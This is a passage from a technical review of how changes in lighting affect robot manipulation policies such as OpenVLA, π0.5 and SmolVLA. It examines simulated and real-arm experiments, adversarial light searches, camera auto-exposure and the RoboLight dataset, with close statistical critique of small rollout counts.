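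It is suspicious that OpenVLA lost none of its successes in moving one object near another when the light changed by up to 20-fold in either direction, but lost almost two thirds of its successes in picking one up. OpenVLA does depend on the camera image when moving objects, since its successes in this task fell from 127 to 44 when Wang and colleagues moved the camera by up to 5 cm and rotated it by up to 5 degrees. Perhaps the light setting had little or no effect on the images in three of the four tasks. If so, Octo's losses in those tasks would come almost entirely from variation between runs. Comparing the images before and after the lighting change would show whether the setting affected them.

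### Why brightening does more harm than dimming

When Wang and colleagues multiplied the default light intensity by less than 2.5, about 70% of the attempts succeeded again. Fewer than half did above 7.5 times the default, and about 40% did above 8 times. Dimming was less harmful, and about 60% succeeded again even at 0.15 times the default intensity.

These rates combine the pick-up task with three tasks in which most policies lost little performance. If the other three tasks kept their average rate at every intensity, the rates for the pick-up task alone would be roughly 59% when the light was brightened less than 2.5 times, 11% when it was brightened more than 8 times, and 43% when it was strongly dimmed.

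Clipping probably explains why brightening is worse. On a scale from 0 to 1, a light factor α turns each linear pixel value $I$ into $\alpha I$, which the image cuts off at 1. After gamma encoding, the stored value is

$$V = 255 \cdot \min(1, \alpha I)^{1/2.2}$$

For three surfaces with linear values of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.50 under the default light, the stored values are:

| Light factor α | Dark surface | Medium surface | Light surface |
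|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 17 | 31 | 48 |
| 1/5 | 31 | 59 | 90 |
| 1 | 65 | 123 | 186 |
| 2.5 | 99 | 186 | 255 |
| 7.5 | 163 | 255 | 255 |
| 20 | 255 | 255 | 255 |

At 7.5 times the default intensity, the medium and light surfaces are both pure white, so the edge between them disappears. At 20 times, all three surfaces are white. Dimming never merges them in this example, but it shrinks the differences between them. The dark and medium surfaces are 58 levels apart under the default light but only 14 apart at 1/20 of it. This smaller difference may confuse a policy trained only on well-lit scenes.

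A real camera with automatic exposure would compensate for much of this, while a simulated camera normally has a fixed exposure.

The way the simulator builds its images may also contribute to the losses. Wang and colleagues used a version of ManiSkill2 designed to match photographs of real scenes, as SimplerEnv is. If their test images included a photographed table, as SimplerEnv's do, the factor α would have changed the brightness of the arm and the objects but not of the table. Dimming a can but not the table changes the contrast between them, and no exposure setting could correct that. The test would then be more like repainting the objects than dimming the lights in a room.

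The average of 61.3% also depends on how often each intensity occurred. If Wang and colleagues drew α evenly between 1 and 20, about two thirds of the brightened scenes had more than 7.5 times the default light, but only about one in six dimmed scenes had less than a fifth of it. A household robot would encounter a different mix of intensities, so 61.3% does not estimate how often these policies would succeed under new lighting in a home.

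### Searching for the most harmful light

An experimenter can search for light settings that make a policy fail, instead of drawing settings at random. *When Lighting Deceives* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) first did this for models that answer questions about images. *Eva-VLA* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) then applied the idea to robot policies in LIBERO. It tested OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT, UniVLA and π0.5, which are all newer than RT-1 and Octo.

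Their light is a round spot that fades toward its edge. At a point $z$ in the scene, its strength is

$$L(z) = I \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z-(x,y)\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $(x, y)$ is the center of the spot, $\sigma$ sets its radius, and $I$ is the intensity at its center. The intensity falls to 61% of $I$ at a distance of $\sigma$ from the center, and to 14% at $2\sigma$.

The spot can fall on the target, next to it or on an empty part of the table. But the formula doesn't account for the angle between the light and the surface or for objects blocking the light, so moving the spot changes where the scene is bright without changing the direction of the light. Eva-VLA therefore can't show whether changing the light's direction does more harm than changing its color.

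The search uses CMA-ES, an optimizer that needs only the policy's outputs. It starts with a normal distribution over the four settings and draws several candidate lights from it each round. The policy attempts the task under each light, and the optimizer then shifts the distribution toward the candidates that hurt performance most. In the first version of the study, Liu and colleagues used ten candidates per round for 50 rounds. Failure rates rose quickly over the first 20 rounds and leveled off after about 40.

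The optimizer ranks the candidates by the score

$$S = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\left(A^{i}_{\text{clean}}, A^{i}_{\text{adv}}\right) + \lambda \cdot \mathbb{1}_{\text{fail}}$$

where $A^{i}_{\text{clean}}$ and $A^{i}_{\text{adv}}$ are the policy's actions at step $i$ under the original and the new light. The cosine is 1 if the two actions point the same way and −1 if they are opposite, so the score rises as the new light pushes the robot away from its usual path. However, a robot can take a different path and still succeed. Liu and colleagues therefore added a large bonus, $\lambda$, for lights that made the task fail.

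They compared the lights found by the search with lights drawn at random. The failure rates for the two OpenVLA models on LIBERO's four suites were:

| Policy and light | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, original | 15.3% | 11.6% | 20.8% | 46.3% | 23.5% |
| OpenVLA, random spot | 28.0% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% | 38.0% |
| OpenVLA, worst spot found | 55.0% | 48.0% | 59.0% | 89.0% | 62.8% |
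| OpenVLA-OFT, random spot | 16.8% | 21.2% | 18.0% | 46.6% | 25.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, worst spot found | 40.4% | 34.8% | 44.2% | 73.6% | 48.2% |

The OpenVLA-OFT rates come from the study's first version, which ran 500 rollouts per suite. In the original scenes, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 4.7% of rollouts. This matches the failure rate in LIBERO-Plus for the model without a wrist camera, so Liu and colleagues probably tested that model.

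OpenVLA-OFT failed less often than OpenVLA under every kind of light, but its failure rate rose by more. The random spot raised the failure rate by 20.9 points for OpenVLA-OFT and 14.5 for OpenVLA, and the worst spot raised it by 43.5 and 39.3 points, respectively. OpenVLA-OFT did better under harmful light because it was already better at the tasks.

OpenVLA lost 14.5 points under a random spot, far less than the 72.1 points it lost under new light in LIBERO-Plus. Both studies used the same tasks, and its success rate in the original scenes was 76.5% in both. The difference probably comes from the lighting, because a spot leaves much of the scene unchanged, while LIBERO-Plus could change the color, shadows and highlights everywhere. Tests labeled "random lighting" can therefore differ widely in difficulty.

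Searching for failures can also exaggerate them, for the same reason that retesting only successes can. A policy that sometimes fails under ordinary light will eventually fail in a search of several hundred attempts, and the optimizer will record that failure as an effect of the light being tested. The best safeguard is to test the chosen light in new rollouts after the search. A control search with constant light would show how many failures happen by chance.

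The range of allowed light intensities also affects the result. If the spot is bright enough to turn the target white in the image, the target is invisible to any policy, so the failure is weak evidence that the policy lacks robustness.

### Real robots and physical spotlights

Liu and colleagues also tested OpenVLA on a real arm with one fixed camera and three tasks (grasping, positioning and placing objects). They ran 50 trials for each of three changes: rotated objects, new lighting, and printed images placed on the table. The attacks made the robot fail in 44.6% of trials on average. This average doesn't isolate the effect of lighting, and most of the failures could have come from rotating the objects, which was the most harmful change in simulation.

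In *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026) propose FLARE, an attack that uses a physical light with optimized settings. They also warn that making a VLA robust to illumination can make it insensitive to color. Such a policy might be unaffected by a colored lamp but fail to find the red cup among cups of other colors.

### Average risk and worst case

Random testing and worst-case testing measure different things. If $f(c)$ is the policy's failure rate under light $c$, and $p(c)$ is how often that light occurs, the two results are

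$$F_{\text{avg}} = \sum_c p(c)\,f(c) \qquad F_{\text{worst}} = \max_c f(c)$$

A policy that always fails in 2% of lighting conditions and never fails in the rest has an average failure rate of 2% and a worst-case failure rate of 100%. A policy that fails 30% of the time in every lighting condition scores 30% on both measures. The two measures therefore rank these policies in opposite order. A test of 100 random lighting conditions also has a 13% chance of missing the first policy's weakness entirely.

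Which kind of change does more harm can also depend on whether the settings are random or worst-case. Besides the light, Liu and colleagues varied the position of a printed image, such as a barcode, on the table. With random settings, OpenVLA-OFT failed 25.6% of the time under the light spot and 21.2% with the printed image. With the worst settings, it failed 48.2% of the time under the light and 56.6% with the image. Most positions of the image were fairly harmless, but the search found some that caused many more failures.

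Average performance under random lighting is more useful for choosing a robot for an ordinary kitchen, if the random lights resemble the kitchen's. Neither study establishes that resemblance, because both drew their lights from ranges the researchers chose, not from measurements of real rooms. Worst-case performance matters more if a single failure could injure someone, or if someone might deliberately point a lamp at the workspace, but it doesn't show how likely the harmful lighting is. A search for the worst case also can't prove that a policy is safe, because a better optimizer might find more harmful lighting.

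*On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* describes a training method that falls between the two. It chooses among 17 kinds of disturbance and automatically identifies the most harmful. The paper reports average gains of 12.6 points over baselines built on π0 and 10.4 points over those built on OpenVLA. These averages cover all 17 disturbances, so they don't show how much the method helps with lighting.

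## An 11.5-fold drop in room light and the effect of automatic exposure

Dimming a simulated lamp, as Wang and colleagues did, darkens the image directly, but a real camera's automatic exposure can offset much of a drop in room light. Cowling (2026), in *Camera equalisation of an 11.5× drop in environmental illuminance*, measured both room light and image brightness and found that the images hardly changed when the light fell 11.5-fold.

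### Eighty rollouts at two light levels

Cowling used an SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, with one fixed camera in front of it and another on its wrist. The arm had 30 seconds to put a green ball in a basket while ignoring two red balls. Four policies learned the task from the same 50 demonstrations, which a person recorded at about 500 lux. The policies were ACT, a diffusion policy and two VLAs, π0.5 and the much smaller SmolVLA.

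On 5 November 2026, each policy made ten attempts with the room's lamps on and the windows uncovered. The next day, each made ten more with the ball in the same ten places, but with the lamps off and the windows partly covered. Illuminance at the workspace averaged 519 lux on the first day and 45 lux on the second, an 11.5-fold drop.

| Policy | 519 lux | 45 lux | Change (points) | 95% interval |
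|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 5 of 10 | 4 of 10 | −10 | −45 to +29 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 | −10 | −42 to +24 |
| Diffusion policy | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | +10 | −28 to +45 |
| π0.5 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 | −36 to +36 |
| All four | 20 of 40 | 19 of 40 | −2.5 | −23 to +19 |

No policy's number of successes changed by more than one. Cowling estimated a 2.4% probability that the policies' average success rate had fallen by at least 20 percentage points, and a 19% probability that it had fallen by at least 10.

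### The images barely got darker

These results don't show that the policies can work with dark images, because they received almost none. On a scale from 0 to 255, mean brightness fell from 161.3 to 155.9 on the front camera (3%) and from 161.6 to 130.4 on the wrist camera (19%).

Because of gamma encoding, these percentages understate the loss of light. With the usual exponent of 2.2, the ratio of linear light between the two conditions is

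$$\frac{L_{\text{low}}}{L_{\text{normal}}} = \left(\frac{V_{\text{low}}}{V_{\text{normal}}}\right)^{2.2}$$

where $V$ is the mean pixel brightness. This gives $0.967^{2.2} = 0.93$ for the front camera and $0.807^{2.2} = 0.62$ for the wrist camera, or about 7% and 38% less light in the images. The conversion is approximate, since real cameras don't follow an exact power curve.

Illuminance at the two camera positions fell by about 90%. With a fixed exposure, mean brightness would have dropped to about 55 on both cameras.

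After the low-light rollouts, Cowling checked the settings and found both cameras on automatic exposure and white balance. To produce the recorded brightness, the front camera must have raised its exposure about tenfold and the wrist camera about sixfold. No rollouts used a locked exposure, so the evidence that automatic exposure kept the images bright is indirect, but it is hard to see what else could have done so.

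Low light hardly changed the colors either. On the front camera, the ratio of red to green was 1.047 in both the training recordings and low light, and color saturation was nearly the same (0.110 and 0.103). The images from the "normal" day differed more from the training data. They were warmer and 47% more saturated, even though the illuminance matched that of the recordings. That day, the wrist camera also picked up a bright reflection on the floor that was absent in training and in low light.

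If the unfamiliar colors or the reflection lowered success in the first day's baseline, they could have hidden a loss on the second day. It is also unclear how much the automatic white balance corrected, because Cowling measured the room light's level but not its color.

### What ten rollouts can detect

Switching off the lamps changed the color and direction of the light as well as its brightness. The policies also ran in the same order on both mornings, while the daylight grew stronger. One person placed the ball by hand and scored each rollout live, knowing which condition was running. Any of these could have hidden a small effect of the dim light. SmolVLA could not have shown a large drop because it succeeded only twice with the lamps on.

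The results for single policies are especially weak evidence. Fisher's exact test calculates how probable a difference at least this large would be if the light had no effect. If a policy succeeds in 7 of 10 rollouts under normal light, it has to fall to 1 of 10 in low light before this probability drops below the usual threshold of 0.05. Cowling simulated thousands of experiments to find out how often the test would detect a real loss:

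| True success rate | Detected with 10 rollouts per condition | Detected with 40 rollouts per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% → 30% | 5% | 36% |
| 70% → 40% | 12% | 72% |
| 70% → 20% | 43% | about 100% |
| 50% → 0% | 62% | about 100% |

With ten rollouts per condition, an experimenter would miss a fall in success rate from 70% to 40% almost nine times out of ten. Finding no significant change in one policy is therefore very weak evidence that the policy was unaffected.

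Cowling accidentally ran the diffusion policy's low-light block a second time, ten minutes after the first and at 59 lux instead of 51, which provided a check on this variation. The policy again succeeded in 7 of 10 trials. It succeeded from five positions both times, failed from one both times, and had different outcomes from the other four. The outcomes therefore matched at 6 of 10 positions, close to the 5.8 expected by chance with a 70% success rate in each run.

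This also limits the benefit of pairing, because putting the ball back on the same mark helps only if its position affects the outcome. Position had some influence, since 29 of the 40 pairs had the same outcome at both light levels, compared with 23.6 expected by chance. Of the other 11 pairs, six changed from success to failure and five from failure to success.

### A similar arm with a fixed exposure

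Zhai, Shi and colleagues (2026) came closer to the missing test in *E-VLA*. They ran SmolVLA on an SO100, the SO-101's predecessor, with a single wrist camera at fixed gain and a fixed exposure time of 10 ms. The arm had to pick up an object and place it in a cup from ten starting positions, with half credit for picking it up. They trained one policy on demonstrations at 200 lux only and another on demonstrations at 200, 100, 75 and 40 lux.

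| Test light | Trained at 200 lux only | Trained at four light levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 100% | 100% |
| 75 lux | 65% | 100% |
| 40 lux | 30% | 80% |
| 30 lux | 0% | 35% |
| 20 lux | 0% | 0% |

The policy trained at 200 lux fell to 30% when the light was five times weaker, while an 11.5-fold drop made no measurable difference in Cowling's experiment. The two tests aren't fully comparable, because the camera that Zhai and colleagues used produced dark images even at 200 lux. Their mean brightness was about 60 out of 255, so they had little brightness to lose.

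Much of the loss at 40 lux came from training without dim demonstrations, since adding them raised success from 30% to 80%. The policy trained with them also had more demonstrations in total, which may have helped. At 20 lux the images were almost black, and neither policy succeeded.

Zhai and colleagues also gave a policy the signal from an event camera, which records brightness changes at each pixel instead of whole pictures. This policy trained at all four light levels and reached 90% success at 20 lux, so the task was still possible in that light, but the ordinary images no longer contained enough information.

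Three software methods that brightened the images after capture raised success at 30 lux from 35% to between 75% and 80%, but at 20 lux they all reached only 10%. Automatic exposure can do better because a longer shutter time collects more light before the camera records the image.

In *RawVLA*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested in simulation whether correcting the image is enough to restore an unchanged policy's performance. They dimmed the scenes in LIBERO and processed the camera images with fixed settings. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 96.8% in normal light to 59.6% in low light and 3.6% in extremely low light. When they added a small network that adjusts exposure, white balance and contrast, without retraining π0.5, success rose to 89.2% in low light and 38.7% in extremely low light.

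Most of the loss in moderately low light was therefore avoidable without a better policy. However, the added network does more than ordinary automatic exposure, because it learned its adjustments from the robot's recorded actions and works on images that combine six frames to reduce noise.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues also changed one image-processing property at a time, and exposure affected success the most. Changing white balance, hue or saturation did comparatively little harm to π0 and related models, which the researchers attribute to the image augmentation used in training them. This supports the idea that some VLAs tolerate color shifts, at least when they affect the whole image.

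### Dim light on other robots

Two other groups found clear losses in dim light on real robots. *Event-VLA* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested π0 and OpenVLA-OFT on four tasks with a Franka arm, with ten trials per task at each light level. *U-DiT Policy* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compared the diffusion policy it introduces, U-DiT, with a standard one on two tasks, stacking blocks and closing a laptop, with five trials of each.

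| Policy | Normal light | Weak light | Dark or nearly dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 30 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 6 of 40 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 28 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Standard diffusion policy | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| U-DiT | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The two VLAs' combined successes fell from 58 to 45 out of 80 in weak light, which is probably a larger drop than chance would produce. The collapse in near-darkness is far too large to be explained by chance.

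The loss for the diffusion policies is probably smaller than it looks. In an earlier test by Wu and colleagues with 20 trials per task, the standard policy stacked the blocks in 75% of trials and closed the laptop in 60%. At those rates, it would have only about a 2% chance of succeeding in all ten normal-light trials. At the rates from the 20-trial test, the two policies together would succeed in about 16 of 20 trials in normal light. They succeeded in 10 in weak light, which would make the loss about 30 percentage points instead of 50.

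Neither paper's main text gives the illuminance or the exposure settings. The rooms may have been darker than 45 lux, or the cameras may have compensated less than Cowling's did. Wu and colleagues used RealSense cameras, which normally start with automatic exposure on, but they don't say whether they left it on. If they did, their results show that automatic exposure doesn't help enough in a sufficiently dark room.

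There was almost no loss in a third test. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation*, reduced the light from about 300 to 27 lux, nearly the same ratio as in Cowling's experiment. Their policy, DAMI, succeeded 49 times out of 50 in the brighter light and 46 in the dimmer light. The entire drop came from one of the five tasks, pushing a cylinder past a line, which fell from 10 of 10 to 7 of 10. Chance could easily explain a drop of that size. The task also included bottles not in the training data, so the policy may have had less margin for error there.

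DAMI's result is weak evidence about policies that use ordinary images, because DAMI is a diffusion policy that receives a cloud of 3D points from a depth camera. The camera, a RealSense D435i, projects its own infrared pattern to measure depth, so it depends much less on room light. Shang and colleagues measured the illuminance with a phone app and don't report the camera's exposure settings. Rotating the camera by about 13 degrees cut successes to 11 out of 50, so the policy was not robust in general.

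### What automatic exposure cannot correct

A camera can compensate for weak light by keeping its shutter open longer or by amplifying the signal. If $E$ is the illuminance, $t$ the shutter time, $g$ the gain and $v$ the speed of an object relative to the camera, then approximately

$$\text{brightness} \propto g\,E\,t \qquad \frac{\text{signal}}{\text{noise}} \propto \sqrt{E\,t} \qquad \text{blur} \propto v\,t$$

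The middle relation holds when most of the noise comes from the random arrival of light. In very dim scenes, the sensor's own noise makes the image even worse.

If the light falls 11.5-fold, raising the gain by the same factor restores the brightness but leaves the signal-to-noise ratio 3.4 times lower. A shutter time 11.5 times longer restores both, but it also makes any motion blur 11.5 times longer. In the earlier example, where a wrist camera 15 cm from a cube moves sideways at 10 cm per second, lengthening the shutter time from 3 ms to about 34 ms increases the blur from 0.4 pixels to 4.5. The cube is about 65 pixels wide, so a policy might tolerate that much blur.

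When Zhai and colleagues lengthened the exposure and dimmed the light to match, SmolVLA's success in the pick-and-place task fell from 100% at 100 ms to 40% at 300 ms and zero at 1,000 ms. A camera running at 30 frames per second cannot expose each frame for more than 33 ms, so exposures this long occur only if the camera's settings allow a lower frame rate.

The settings on both of Cowling's cameras allowed this, but the recordings show little sign that it happened. The share of repeated frames rose only from 10% to 13% on the front camera and from 7.5% to 9.4% on the wrist camera. After a correction for brightness, the wrist images were as sharp as before. The effect on noise is unknown because video compression removed most of the grain from the recordings, whereas the policies received uncompressed images.

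Exposure also cannot correct uneven lighting, because it multiplies the whole image by one number. Suppose a desk lamp lights one part of a table ten times as strongly as the rest, giving linear values of 0.5 and 0.05 and encoded values of 186 and 65. If the camera raises the exposure fivefold, the darker part rises to 136, but the bright part clips at 255, and a white cup under the lamp becomes indistinguishable from the table. If a bright reflection fills much of the wrist camera's view, the camera may instead lower its exposure and darken the object that the robot is about to grasp.

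Camera settings mainly remove uniform changes in brightness or tint, so if a robot seems to tolerate a new light color, its camera may be part of the reason. These settings cannot undo new shading and shadows or correct two differently tinted lights at once.

### What to lock, log and compare

Cowling recommends locking the exposure at the setting used in training to test whether the policy itself tolerates darkness. A test of light color requires locking the white balance too. To test whether the whole robot works in a dim kitchen, the camera should keep the automatic settings it had during training. Changing a setting between recording and testing alters the images, even if the change corrects a mistake. For instance, Cowling's front camera had its flicker filter set for 60 Hz lights in a country with 50 Hz mains.

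Testing both light levels with automatic and locked exposure would show how much automatic exposure changes the loss in success rate caused by dimmer light. With 40 rollouts in each of the four combinations and success rates near 50%, the difference between the losses under the two exposure settings would have a margin of error of about 31 percentage points. The test could therefore detect only a large effect, such as the one that the fixed-exposure results from Zhai and colleagues suggest.

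The log should include shutter time, gain, white balance, backlight compensation, focus and frame rate for every block of rollouts, because reconnecting a camera can silently reset them. Illuminance is still worth recording at several points, along with the light's color and direction, but it can't replace comparing the images with the training recordings. *SimWeaver* reports that a camera's colors drifted within seconds under locked settings, so this comparison is necessary even when the settings are locked.

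In Cowling's low-light rollouts, success was more common when the front camera's images were brighter on average (a correlation of 0.40). This may not be an effect of light, because the average also depends on where the arm and ball were and how long the rollout lasted. The first frame of each rollout is therefore the best one for comparing brightness.

Alternating the light levels within one session would separate the effect of light from the effect of the day. A second person could also score the videos without knowing the room's light level, if the images are similar enough to hide it. Testing more than two levels could also show where performance starts to fall. *RoHIL* (2026) describes a test on a real Franka arm that increases the lighting shift from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps, with 30 rollouts per condition.

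## RoboLight: color, direction and intensity varied one at a time

Lighting tests on real robots often change the light's brightness, color and direction together. Jin and colleagues built RoboLight to vary these properties separately. It contains 2,800 recordings of a real arm under controlled light. They used the same setup to test a diffusion policy after weakening only the blue light, only the lamps on one side, or all the light equally.

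### Inside the Light Cube

The "Light Cube" is a frame about 2 m long and 1.1 m wide, with curtains around and above it that block daylight and the glow of computer monitors. Eight color LED bulbs form an octagon around the table. Software controls each bulb's color and brightness separately, and a single bulb can supply up to 320 lux at the center. One camera views the table from the side, and another is mounted on the wrist of the seven-jointed arm.

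A person guides the arm through the task by hand once. The robot then repeats that motion under each light, running it backwards after each pass to return the objects to their starting places. Two recordings of the same motion should differ only in the light, but an object may start slightly out of place or sit differently in the gripper, and such errors grow along the trajectory. Jin and colleagues therefore had to inspect the recordings manually.

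The side camera delivers raw 16-bit images. Software removes noise without blurring edges, corrects lens darkening toward the corners, applies white balance, color correction and gamma encoding, and saves a PNG for the policy. Jin and colleagues calibrate the lamps and these image settings before every recording session, using a color board to set exposure and white balance. They don't say whether they kept the settings fixed when they later tested the policy under different lighting. If they recalibrated for each new light, the software would have canceled part of the change.

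### Colored cubes, a dark donut and shiny objects

Jin and colleagues chose three tasks, each sensitive to a different property of the light. In the first, the robot stacks a green cube on a red one and a blue cube on top. A cube can be nearly invisible under some colors of light. In the second, the robot hangs a dark donut-shaped object on a Y-shaped stand, and both cast strong shadows when the light comes from one side. In the third, it puts three silver objects (one matte, one glossy and one metallic) into a basket and leaves three matte black objects on the table. The silver objects look very different as the light gets stronger, while the black ones hardly change.

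They recorded 200 episodes under each of 14 lights:

| Task | Lights, with illuminance at the center |
|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | White 700 lux, red 172, green 335, blue 72, purple 95 |
| Hanging the donut | Four sides 330 lux, front 82, rear 80, left 73, right 76, left and right together 144 |
| Sorting shiny objects | White at 140, 700 and 1,400 lux |

The colored lights differ in illuminance as well as color, but the difference in brightness is smaller for a camera than the lux figures suggest. Lux weights light by the sensitivity of the human eye, which is low for blue.

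### Blending two recordings

Because light adds up in raw images, Jin and colleagues could create new lighting from pairs of recordings. For each moment $t$, they mixed the two images as

$$I^{t}_{\lambda} = \lambda I^{t}_{1} + (1-\lambda) I^{t}_{2}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of the first recording, between 0 and 1. Blending 56% of the 140-lux image with 44% of the 1,400-lux image, for instance, gives an image of the scene at about 700 lux. The arm has to be in the same place in both images, or the blend would show two faint arms, which is why the robot repeats a single motion. Varying $\lambda$ in steps of 0.01 produced 196,000 synthetic episodes. That number corresponds to 98 blends for each of 200 motions and each of ten pairs of lights.

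The weights always add up to 1, so an equal blend of the left-lit and right-lit images has half as much light as both lamps give together. The blend's exposure has to be doubled to match a real photograph taken with both lamps on, which is easy with raw images.

Blending images produces synthetic episodes with many balances of light from the four lamp positions, but it can't simulate a lamp in a new position. Mixing the front-lit and left-lit images produces two faint shadows, one from each lamp, whereas a lamp halfway between them would cast one darker shadow in a direction that neither recording contains.

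To check whether the blends are good enough for training, Jin and colleagues chose one recorded lighting condition for each task and synthesized it as well. They used purple light for stacking, left and right lights together for the donut task, and 700 lux for sorting. They trained one diffusion policy on the synthetic images and another on the real ones, then ran each 20 times under the real light.

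| Task | Trained on real light | Trained on synthetic light |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cubes | 0.70 (14 of 20) | 0.65 (13 of 20) |
| Hanging the donut | 0.95 (19 of 20) | 0.80 (16 of 20) |
| Sorting shiny objects | 0.35 (7 of 20) | 0.25 (5 of 20) |

Over the three tasks, the policies trained on synthetic light succeeded in 34 of 60 trials and the others in 40 of 60. Jin and colleagues call these results comparable. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 26 percentage points worse to 7 better, so the synthetic images may be just as good or noticeably worse.

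RoboLight suggests that small mismatches between the synthetic and real light may explain the gap between results with synthetic and real images. The illuminance readings point to a mismatch in the purple light. The left and right lamps gave 73 and 76 lux separately and 144 together, close to the sum. Red and blue gave 172 and 72 lux, but purple, which has both channels at their maximum, gave only 95. The bulbs apparently weaken the channels when they mix colors, so real purple may contain a different ratio of red to blue than an equal blend does. But chance explains the gap at least as well, because the synthetic images did almost as well as real ones for purple and trailed by more in the donut task, where the readings do add up.

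It would have been useful to also train a policy on the unblended red and blue recordings. If that policy did equally well under purple light, the variety of the recordings would matter more than the blending.

### Three ways to halve the light

Jin and colleagues then tested the policies trained on real light under one of three changes: a 50% reduction in the blue channel, the right-side lamps, or all the light. Each policy made 20 attempts under each change, for a total of 180. The reference light was the one in the training recordings, which was purple for stacking.

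RoboLight reports success rates for each cube and position errors only for the stacking task. The position error is the distance between where the gripper closed to pick up a cube and where the cube was.

| Light | Red cube: success, error | Green cube: success, error | Blue cube: success, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference (purple) | 0.80, 11.8 mm | 0.70, 13.2 mm | 0.70, 6.0 mm |
| Blue light halved | 0.80, 15.6 mm | 0.40, 21.8 mm | 0.40, 12.9 mm |
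| Right-side lamps halved | 0.55, 26.9 mm | 0.30, 26.6 mm | 0.10, 15.2 mm |
| All light halved | 0.50, 24.6 mm | 0.25, 19.0 mm | 0.20, 15.8 mm |

Placing the blue cube completes the stack, so the final success rate fell from 0.70 to 0.40 with less blue light, 0.10 with weaker lamps on the right and 0.20 with half the light. This order fits the claim that policies cope better with a color shift than with a change in direction. Fisher's exact test shows how well 20 rollouts per light support it:

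| Comparison of final success | Successes out of 20 | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and blue halved | 14 and 8 | 0.11 |
| Reference and right side halved | 14 and 2 | 0.0002 |
| Reference and all light halved | 14 and 4 | 0.004 |
| Blue halved and right side halved | 8 and 2 | 0.065 |
| Blue halved and all light halved | 8 and 4 | 0.30 |
| Right side halved and all light halved | 2 and 4 | 0.66 |

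Weakening the right side or all of the light clearly hurt the policy. The loss from weakening the blue could be chance, but the data are just as compatible with a true loss of 30 points, so they don't show that the policy tolerated the color shift.

The most important comparison for the claim, 8 against 2, has a p-value of 0.065 in Fisher's test, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. That test is conservative with small samples, and another standard method gives a range of 3 to 52 percentage points for the difference. The policy was probably more sensitive to the weaker right side than to the weaker blue, but the size of the difference is very uncertain. If the true rates are 40% and 10%, an experimenter would need about 38 rollouts under each light for an 80% chance of a significant result.

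Jin and colleagues warn that differences in the objects' starting positions may have influenced the results. They also trained one policy for the task, so any weaknesses from that training run are common to all four rows.

### The changes were not equally severe

A 50% cut sounds like the same dose each time, but it changes the image by very different amounts.

Halving the right-side lamps also dims the scene. If the eight bulbs are equally bright and at most four of them count as right-side, the center of the table loses no more than a quarter of its light. After gamma encoding, its pixel values fall by at most 12%, compared with 27% when all the light is halved. The smaller loss of light did at least as much harm, so dimming is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But it could explain much of the harm if this policy was already failing at three quarters of normal brightness.

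The direction test also left every lamp in place. If three of the eight bulbs are on the right, dimming them leaves the right-facing side of a cube with about half as much light as the left-facing side, where before the two were equal. The shadows hardly change, because each bulb supplies only an eighth of the light. Where a cube blocks one lamp, the shadowed patch of table is 87.5% as bright as the table around it before the change and about 85% or 92% as bright afterwards, depending on which side the blocked lamp is on. The worst result in the stacking task therefore came from uneven shading and some dimming, while the shadows stayed in place. It doesn't show what happens when a lamp moves and the shadows move with it.

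The donut task is a better test of shadows because only two lamps were on. When the lamps are equally bright, each shadow is half as bright as its surroundings. Dimming the right lamp to half strength darkens the left lamp's shadow to a third of the surrounding brightness and lightens the right lamp's shadow to two thirds, but the outlines still don't change.

The color test started from purple light, which is an unusual baseline. Purple light contains no green, so the green cube looks almost black whatever the white balance. Halving the blue makes the light a reddish purple, which poorly approximates the change from daylight to a yellowish lamp in a kitchen.

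The color and intensity tests also overlap because the purple light contains only red and blue. The color test halves the blue, and the intensity test halves the red as well, which preserves the hue. It would therefore be surprising if the intensity test did much less harm than the color test.

The amount of harm a twofold drop did is more surprising, because SmolVLA still succeeded every time after a drop of the same size in the fixed-exposure test by Zhai and colleagues.

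One possible reason for the difference is that Jin and colleagues trained their policy from scratch on recordings made under a single light in a curtained box, so its training data had no variation in brightness. SmolVLA, by contrast, started from a pretrained model. The generalist policies in *RoboLab* also coped well with strong directional light in simulation, so the drop to 2 successes in 20 may be weak evidence about VLAs.

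A fairer comparison would hold the total light constant, for example by brightening the left lamps while dimming the right ones. It would start from white light and test each change at several strengths. The experimenter could then compare changes that alter pixel values by the same average amount.

### Color shifts and the other two tasks

Jin and colleagues compared the three changes across all three tasks and concluded that color shifts led to the "most consistent performance drop". This can be true even though the color shift did the least damage in stacking, because a change that does moderate harm in every task is more consistent than one that ruins a single task and does little in the others.

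RoboLight's conclusion still counts against the claim that policies tolerate color shifts. The objects in the donut and sorting tasks are dark, silver or black, so the policy can't have needed color names or hues to tell the targets apart. If weakening the blue light also lowers performance on these tasks, the policy must depend on the overall tint of the image.

With 20 rollouts per condition, however, a consistent drop is hard to distinguish from luck. The sorting policy succeeded only 7 times in the reference light, so it would have to fall to 1 success for Fisher's test to give a p-value below 0.05. The donut policy succeeded 19 times and would have to fall to 13. Small drops across all three tasks suggest a real effect, but each policy's three results under changed lighting are compared with the same 20 reference rollouts. If a policy got lucky in those rollouts, all three lighting changes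 would look harmful.

Jin and colleagues designed the stacking task to be sensitive to color, but color changes caused its smallest drop in performance. It was still the task most sensitive to lighting overall. Stacking requires three good grasps and three good placements in a row, so a slight loss of accuracy lowers performance more than in the donut task, which requires only one of each.

### Closing the gripper in the wrong place

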